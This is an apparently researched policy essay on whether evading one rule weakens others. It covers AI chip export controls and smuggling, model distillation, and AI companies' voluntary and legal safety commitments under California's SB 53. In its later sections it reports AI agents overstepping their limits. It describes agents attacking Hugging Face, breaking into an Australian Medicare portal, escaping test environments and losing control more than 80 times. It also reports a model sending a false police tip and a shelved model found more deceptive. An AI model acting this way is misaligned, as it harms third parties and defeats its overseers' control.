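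Some companies reacted within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, reports that Nvidia told its partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has stalled or collapsed. If that is right, the companies with the most to lose obeyed a demanding rule before anyone could inspect them.

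### How many chips get through

The Washington think tank CNAS estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated the total up to the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit converts weaker and stronger chips into a number of H100s. The total would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

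The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If investigators had traced 130,000 chips to China, the true total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI considered rates across that span, with a median of 25%. Its second estimate, based on the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China and how many each sold, was somewhat higher.

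Customs records provide similar evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. False declarations would produce such a gap. Exporters could also produce a gap, though probably a smaller one, by honestly declaring ordinary servers as bound for a third place that then sent them on to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

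Prosecutors have brought much bigger cases. The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. The department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes March 2026 charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men. Prosecutors say the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

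In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another arrest in October. Apart from the Houston plea, these are allegations.

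### Offences that come with the job

Smugglers break other laws besides export controls. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida case in which four people face 38 charges, counting each defendant's separately. Only 12 are for breaking export-control law, while six are for smuggling and 20 are for money laundering.

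All 38 charges arise from four shipments, two of which law enforcement stopped, though a critic of the controls could say that each breach produced two more offences against neighbouring laws. American law treats sending money into the country to promote certain crimes as money laundering, so each bank transfer from a foreign buyer of smuggled goods can be a separate laundering offence. Prosecutors say the four defendants received more than $3.89 million from China in this way.

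Lying about the destination is just as hard to avoid. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on where it is going, so someone without a licence has to name a false buyer or country. In the Houston case, the owner admitted to smuggling, and according to court documents, the shipping papers misstated the goods and their recipients. The Supermicro defendants allegedly forged records of who would use the servers and set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors to find. Prosecutors also charged them with conspiring to defraud the United States.

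These offences count as spillover under the definition used so far, because nobody would have told the lies if the controls did not exist. They resemble the false training reports in the US Army, where one rule made it almost necessary to break another. But they don't show that a smuggler has become more dishonest about anything else, since he may declare his other cargo accurately and pay his taxes in full.

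To find a wider decline, a researcher would have to check whether he also misdeclares goods he could lawfully ship, and whether he did so less before he began dealing in chips. Court records seldom show this, because prosecutors describe the conduct they have to prove. The records also cover only people who got caught.

There is some evidence, though, that other companies kept to the rules. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), a *Fortune* article, describes three people accused of ordering 750 servers for $170 million on behalf of buyers in Thailand who were fronts for customers in China. A Department of Justice announcement likewise says that they used the names of Thai companies. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a second order, for 500 servers, also failed. The Supermicro defendants allegedly went to such trouble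 with the replicas partly to fool their own employer's compliance team.

### A ban on one chip and demand for another

The H20 ban comes closer to an experiment. Until April 2025 Chinese companies could lawfully buy this weaker chip, and they had bought almost $18 billion worth. The United States then required a licence for it. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. The most sought-after and widely available of these was the B200, a much stronger chip that the older controls already banned. When the United States lifted the H20 restrictions in July, demand on the grey market seemed to fall.

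If the timing reflects cause and effect, a new rule about one chip led people to break an existing rule about another. The new rule had removed their lawful alternative, so they may have broken the older one without losing respect for it.

However, the B200 was also new on the market, so smuggling of it would probably have grown that spring anyway. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began in 2024, and servers that reached China in late April had presumably been ordered before the H20 ban. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers moved to more powerful models.

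### Buyers who never accepted the rule

Most theories of spillover assume that people once respected the rule-maker. A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips owes the US Commerce Department no loyalty, and selling controlled chips isn't illegal inside China. The Chinese embassy told *Fortune* that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security". Hong Kong's chief executive has said that his city will enforce only United Nations sanctions. These buyers and officials already have little belief in the legitimacy of American rules, so a badly designed control can't weaken it much.

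Lost legitimacy could matter more among the Americans, Taiwanese and Singaporeans who handle the chips on the way. They deal with the US government regularly, and many work for companies that depend on it. They also have reason to find its position confusing, because on the day in December 2025 that the Justice Department announced the Houston case, the government said it would allow exports of one of the chip models the smugglers had been shipping.

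Robinson would expect such reversals to weaken the law's moral credibility. But the Houston smuggling had ended by May, and nobody has surveyed chip brokers about their respect for the law before and after the reversals. Money is enough to explain the smuggling. Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors the grey market in chips, told *Fortune* that "the money is just too good". CNAS estimated that three reported smuggling cases likely made $140 million in profit, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million.

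BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Smuggling increased in 2025, but this does not show that the unenforced rule weakened compliance with other chip controls. BIS dropped the rule just before most companies had to start complying with it, so nobody had time to get used to breaking it. BIS also dropped it during the H20 ban, and no data can separate the effects of the two.

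### Networks that carry other goods

Chip smugglers have shell companies, bank accounts and freight agents that could serve other illegal trades. If chip smuggling funded networks that then supplied Russia's arms makers, the spillover would be serious.

StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, found 55 companies in Hong Kong that sent Russia at least $55 million worth of sanctioned goods between the start of 2024 and February 2025 (*Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion*, 2025). It says Iran and North Korea also use the city to evade sanctions. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) quotes researchers who say evasion networks have "repeatedly exploited" gaps in enforcement through hubs such as Hong Kong.

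The dates don't support the idea that chip controls built these networks. Western governments imposed the main sanctions on Russia months before the first chip controls of October 2022. StateWatch found that 38% of the suppliers it examined were founded after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so most already existed. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, describes two Hong Kong affiliates of the graphics card maker Palit that supplied sensitive goods to some of the same Russian buyers before and after the invasion. Kharon's account isn't about smuggled AI chips. Chip smugglers may have hired existing middlemen who had gained their experience with other goods.

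The prosecutions also do not show the same people smuggling AI chips to China and components to Russia. The Justice Department's accounts of the Florida and Supermicro cases mention only chips for China. Its account of the Houston case refers to other destinations without naming them. *Fortune* describes chips flowing to both China and Russia, but the goods differ. Russia mostly wants cheap, common components for missiles and drones, available from many sellers, whereas a single AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and comes from one of a few manufacturers.

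StateWatch says Hong Kong's government has for years failed to enforce UN sanctions against North Korea, and that this "effectively enabled other actors to follow suit". Such spillover is plausible, since a smuggler who sees North Korean trade go unpunished learns that Hong Kong may not punish other sanctioned trade either. But the city's leaders have also said openly that they won't enforce Western sanctions, so a Russian buyer wouldn't need the North Korean example to expect leniency.

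### One enforcer for many rules

BIS enforces controls on chips bound for China, almost every kind of controlled good bound for Russia, and exports of certain firearms. Evasion of one control is therefore most likely to weaken the others by taking up the time of the staff who enforce them all, much as Prohibition cases affected other federal laws by crowding the courts.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025) reports 247 enforcement positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2024, up from 171 in 2013. In July 2026 the bureau's head, Kessler, told Congress that the number was 299, with only 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad, and that resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He asked for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) puts the average agent's load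 at 26 cases and 19 leads. An agent who works 230 days a year and divides them equally among her cases has about nine days for each, or five if she also follows up every lead, while a large smuggling case can take years.

BIS had a reason to describe itself as overwhelmed, because it was asking for money. GAO, which had no such motive, agreed that the work had grown but found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. The new rule on remote access will probably add to the work, because agents will have to find out who is using a data centre as well as where its chips are.

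Evasion of the chip controls doesn't show that they have weakened related rules. BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and the largest recent cases concerned neighbouring rules. Applied Materials settled for $252 million over chip-making equipment, and BIS fined Cadence Design Systems $95 million over chip-design software. Kessler said that too many firms had once seen export controls as a cost of doing business, and that this had changed. If he is right, worry about AI chips brought attention and money to the whole system, which would be a helpful spillover.

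Fines are a poor measure of compliance, however, because they usually punish conduct from years earlier. Cadence's illegal transfers ended in 2021, before the chip controls existed. A better measure would be how many Russian or firearms cases BIS agents have closed without investigation since 2022, compared with the years before. Neither GAO nor Kessler gives this figure.

### Distillation

Developers who can't get enough chips can save computing power by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported.

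Distillation is common and not itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so a company that does this breaks its contract, and may also break the law if it uses false accounts to get access. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. They were appealing to a descriptive norm, and their description of what developers do is largely accurate.

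The companies' terms neighbour the chip controls because both limit Chinese developers' access to American AI. If distillation grew because of the controls, that growth could be a spillover. But the government sets the controls and the companies set their own terms, and a developer might break one without thinking about the other.

The low cost of copying a model's answers explains much of the practice, even without export controls. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training a small model called Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model. Chip controls did not apply to them in California. They limited the model to research because OpenAI's terms ruled out competing products. A Chinese company with all the chips it wanted would still have had a reason to copy good answers instead of paying people to write them.

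A chip shortage could still increase distillation, because developers with fewer chips have less room to experiment and gain more from every shortcut. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare developers in China with equally ambitious ones in countries outside the controls, or check whether Chinese companies sent fewer suspicious queries when the H20 went back on sale. American AI companies have the records for the second test. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the evidence supports at most the claim that chip controls made distillation somewhat more attractive than it already was. How much distillation helps is also disputed. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

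### Cold War lists and encryption

The United States has run broad technology controls before. From 1949, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. By the 1980s its lists covered a wide range of industrial goods, and the US government added controls of its own. In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a panel of the US National Academies judged the lists too broad and estimated that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. The panel argued that governments should concentrate on fewer goods, mainly because of enforcement capacity and commercial cost.

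The best-known breach came to light the same year. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines and control equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The exporters told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler type, so this smuggling also involved false paperwork. But even a very short control list would have included those machines, and a large contract was reason enough for Toshiba Machine to break the rules, whether or not it thought the lists absurd.

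Japan responded with heavier penalties. CoCom governments cut the industrial list sharply in 1990 and 1991 and dissolved the committee in 1994. If the long list had made companies disregard export controls in general, the cuts should have made them more careful about the controls that remained, such as those on weapons and nuclear technology. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the collapse of the Soviet Union, the main customer for much of the smuggling, would make any before-and-after comparison hard to interpret.

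Export controls on encryption were closer to unenforceable. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies generally couldn't export it without a licence. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which they could lawfully export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

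Big companies mostly obeyed the export rule on encryption. Netscape sold foreigners a version of its web browser with weaker encryption, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of its encrypted messages in about eight days. The industry lobbied against the rule, and individual critics challenged it in court. In 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption after a single technical review.

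There is no sign that programmers who shared PGP went on to ignore controls on missile parts, or that Netscape became careless about sanctions. Both objected publicly to one rule. This fits the view that people judge rules one at a time, though nobody counted breaches of other export laws before and after 2000.

Chips are easier to control than encryption was, because few companies can make the best ones and servers have to be physically shipped. Distillation is more like encryption, since it requires only access to a model and enough questions. If Congress banned it outright, the ban would probably be harder to enforce than the chip controls.

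## Whether broken voluntary AI commitments weaken other AI obligations

Overworked inspectors enforce export controls, but no inspectors check the safety promises that AI companies have made since 2023, and the companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow safety plans that they write themselves. A company used to bending its voluntary promises might treat this very similar legal duty the same way.

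### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer. The companies intended to keep all eight promises until laws on the same subjects came into force.

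Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research centre GovAI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow such frameworks. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI, Elon Musk's company, missed its own deadline for this by six months. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to company safety policies.

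### What they could show by the end of 2024

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched the documents each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each question if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

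| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

In the published version, Wang and colleagues put the average at 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (A passage in the preprint gives 22.9% instead. That can't be right, because no company met more than two of the three tests on weights, so the average could be at most 21%.)

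A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. But only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and a company that protects its weights well has a good reason to keep its security measures private. The 17% therefore shows how little companies disclosed about their security, and they may have done much more.

Other scores are too generous. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that generate neither got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

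The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were already a better fit for the July group's business.

### How the frameworks changed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers company safety in general. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to specified danger levels.

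The overall grades barely reflect this. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while OpenAI slipped from C+ to C and Meta rose from D to D+. The grades are also subjective. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its worries. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. It is easier to establish whether a company changed a pledge, because the companies publish their frameworks.

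| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI lets itself adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| August 2025 | xAI replaces a draft made up largely of placeholders with a full framework |
| Shortly before January 2026 | Anthropic publishes a separate, thinner framework to satisfy California law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause |
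| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework to satisfy California and EU law |

Anthropic's February revision was the most conspicuous. Under the old policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place or stop developing and releasing models until it had. From the second version on, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

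The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves used to be a commitment and is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy's fifth version that year, keeps this separation. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it added public reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

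Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but grew more positive, particularly because the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals make Anthropic more transparent. They worried less than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic changed the rule openly before it had to break it, as did the five states that left the landmine treaty, though no treaty required Anthropic to give notice.

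Not every revision weakened a framework. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company.

### Impossible, vague or merely costly

It is more useful to call a voluntary promise unrealistic if the company could not have kept it than if it is unenforced or far from normal practice. Almost every promise here would count as unrealistic on those other two grounds, because no inspector enforces voluntary promises and companies make them in order to go beyond normal practice.

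| Promise | What happened | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safeguards for far more capable models | Became recommendations to the industry | Partly impossible for one company |
| White House signatories: "empowering trust and safety teams" | Researchers struggled to say what would count | Vague |
| OpenAI: special safeguards for models with high cyber risk | Released a model without them, according to critics | Vague, says OpenAI |
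| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped | Costly |
| xAI: release no model that lies more than half the time on a particular test | Released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week later | Costly |
| Google: new risk tests after a big jump in performance | Relied at first on tests of an older model, according to Gallagher | Costly, but not very |

Only the first row contains anything impossible. Anthropic (2026) wrote that some of its planned safeguards might prove "outright impossible" without collective action. For example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

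But Anthropic had promised to put the safeguards in place or pause, so keeping the promise was always possible. It feared that if it paused, less careful rivals would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. If it was right, keeping the promise might have been unwise as well as expensive. So even the best example of an unrealistic promise is doubtful, and most of the others failed for more ordinary reasons.

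It is harder to tell whether a company has broken a vague promise. Anthropic found its capability levels much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.

A promise that is hard to keep can put pressure on a neighbouring norm, honest testing. If a test result would force a company to halt, the company has a reason to hope for a reassuring result. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's new policy, as saying that the old one created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". US Army officers who signed off on training that never happened were under similar pressure.

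Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, though he is not a neutral source. Anthropic's conduct partly supports his view. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it says it has been cautious when unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But those safeguards came at what Anthropic called reasonable cost. The temptation to give in would have been stronger at the next level, and Anthropic changed the policy before reaching it.

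### Whether weaker promises lower the legal floor

Three sets of legal rules now build on company frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and forbids them to mislead people about whether they comply. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI impose similar duties, although the code applies only to companies that sign it.

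SB 53 leaves little to the regulator. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that it sets no particular standards for what companies disclose about managing catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described its demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it, change it as needed and don't violate it.

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its legal duty did not change, because it had already published a separate document as its California framework. If the policy had been that framework, Anthropic could have lowered its own legal duty by rewriting it. OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it meets "baseline legal requirements", while the older Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further.

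In these two cases, the law seems to have influenced the promises, not the other way round. A law that holds companies to their commitments gives them a reason to split those commitments between two documents and put the ambitious ones in the document that doesn't bind them. Gallagher says that Anthropic's legal framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. A company might also want two documents for harmless reasons. Anthropic's stated reason is that laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" in ways that may not suit its own policy.

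Voluntary commitments may have led to stricter legal requirements. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that lawmakers then drew on these voluntary standards. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but Williams and Freund, who don't work there, also call the frameworks a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Before 2026, no California law required developers to have a framework.

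Lawmakers might have passed something stronger if the companies had promised nothing. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But Newsom's stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He did not argue that the companies' promises made the bill unnecessary.

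SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in the spring of 2026. At that rate it took in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a company that obeys SB 53 probably does so because of its reputation or what lawmakers might do next.

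### The alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project made its first complaint in February 2026, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not seem to have put those safeguards in place.

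OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The next complaint was about risk tiers missing from OpenAI's safety reports. OpenAI's legal framework, published in May, covers four categories of risk. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, and loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra. None of the safety reports for these releases assigned a tier in any category, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest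 model releases*. By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three breaches that year.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, though the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment of loss of control. The legal framework also gives OpenAI some discretion, because it commits the company to using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. OpenAI could also have worked out the tiers without publishing them, although outsiders could not then check.

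The attorney general has sued over something else, a cyberattack that OpenAI's experimental agents carried out in July 2026 on another AI company, Hugging Face. He opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit in November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. No court has ruled on any of this.

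The lawsuit could give voluntary promises legal force by another route. The state alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, a company could face penalties for breaking a promise that no safety law required it to make. Companies might respond by keeping their promises or by promising less.

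The Berlin experiments suggest that disrespect spreads most easily between rules that ask for the same behaviour. If so, a company's duty to follow its legally required framework should be among the obligations most exposed to broken voluntary commitments. OpenAI loosened its voluntary framework in 2025 and faced accusations under SB 53 in 2026, which is consistent with this, but a hurry to release models would explain both even if neither affected the other.

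Anthropic's record fits this idea less well. Anthropic made the most conspicuous retreat, yet these complaints are all about OpenAI. The lack of complaints about Anthropic may not mean much, since Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework, which it designed to be easy to comply with.

The February dispute shows one way a weakness in a promise can become a weakness in a legal duty. The framework was unclearly worded when it was only a promise, so when SB 53 required OpenAI to follow it, the legal duty was unclear too. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI losing respect for the law.

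### Late disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to *Fortune*.

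Both companies had promised the White House that they would share information about risks with governments. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, only these two got the point for doing so, because both had agreed to give a US government institute access to their models. If broken promises led to secrecy, one would not have expected these two companies to be late.

There is no sign that either delay broke SB 53. The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but KQED reports that the term covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations. A state official told a hearing in August that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB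 53".

Slow detection also differs from concealment, because a company can be slow due to poor monitoring, however seriously it takes its promises. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Part of Anthropic's delay was the time it took to notice the tip.

The state's complaint makes the more serious charge that OpenAI has refused to describe all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Withholding the details might show contempt for a legal duty, but a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to say little anyway.

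Counting late disclosures would be a poor way to compare companies, because a company that discloses nothing would have none to count. By July 2026, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that had told the public about a model escaping its test environment, and Meta disclosed incidents later. The study by Wang and colleagues does give low scores to companies that say nothing.

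### Promises that held

OpenAI has kept some demanding promises since it weakened its pledge to pause. In August 2026 it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. It paused work on the model and moved it into isolated testing, according to Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*. This source is a personal blog post, but *Fortune* confirms that OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra the critical rating. OpenAI released the model in early September, so the pause was short.

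A few weeks later OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Giving up a launch is a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a risk tier, so OpenAI must still care about some of its own rules.

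The shelving came about a month after the attorney general opened his investigation and a day before he served the subpoena. OpenAI may have acted partly because of the investigation, in which case legal pressure strengthened a voluntary standard. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have also called for a stronger SB 53. That fits Depoorter and Tontrup's suggestion that visible rule-breaking can create demand for enforcement.

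### A test that could work

One test is to check whether the companies that Wang and colleagues scored lowest later do worse on their legal duties than similar companies. But SB 53's main duties apply only to the largest developers, and many of the low scorers, such as Adobe and Palantir, probably don't qualify. The companies most likely to qualify are the big developers at the top of the table, whose scores all lie between 67% and 83%. Any gap could also reflect general carelessness, as with the hundred firms. So far, the comparison shows the opposite of what erosion would predict, because the most accused company had the highest score.

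A better study would follow each company over time. For every model released since January 2026, independent readers could check whether the developer had published each assessment that its own legal framework calls for. They could then compare how a company's record changed after it weakened a voluntary promise with how the records of companies that left their promises unchanged moved over the same months. They should also check an unrelated duty, such as answering customers' privacy requests on time. If that slipped too, a general decline in care would be a more likely cause than the weakened promise.

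Such a study would take a long time because it would need many assessments. Suppose a company publishes 90% of the required assessments before it weakens a promise and 75% afterwards, and the study covers 40 required assessments from each period. The margin of error on the 15-point fall is about 16 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Anthropic's revision can't be used for such a study, because SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when the revision came out.

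Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in October 2026 that companies had begun work to adopt a new self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump. This may be the next opportunity to study whether broken voluntary commitments weaken compliance with other obligations. Researchers could record now what each company promises and how well it meets its legal duties, before any of the new promises are broken.

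### Who stops believing

So far there is little evidence that breaking voluntary commitments has made AI companies less careful about the law, and the few cases have other explanations. The risk to legal duties looks modest and comes mainly from vague wording and thin legal frameworks.

The risk to future promises is larger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider the companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund say that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's word, and they worry that other companies will use its policy revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

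Lost trust can change what companies do even if their attitude to rules stays the same. Suppose that keeping a promise would delay a launch and cost a company $50 million, while breaking it would cost $1 million in lost business for every 1% of customers who had believed it. If 60% of customers believed the promise, breaking it would cost $60 million, so the company would keep it. If earlier disappointments had cut that share to 30%, breaking it would cost only $30 million, so the company would break it. A fine under SB 53 would hardly change this calculation, but a law with larger fines could, because fines don't depend on whether customers believed the company.

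## Whether broad AI prohibitions weaken other AI rules

A company can rewrite its own safety promise if it finds it too burdensome, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but people who find a prohibition imposed by others too strict can only obey it, break it openly or hide what they do. Hiding is the most likely way for a ban on AI to damage other AI rules, because many of those rules depend on people admitting what they have done.

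### A conference that caught its reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on researchers to judge one another's papers. In 2025 it banned them from using AI to do so. In 2026 it tried two policies, a complete ban and a looser policy that let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. It did not impose the ban on anyone who had asked for the looser policy.

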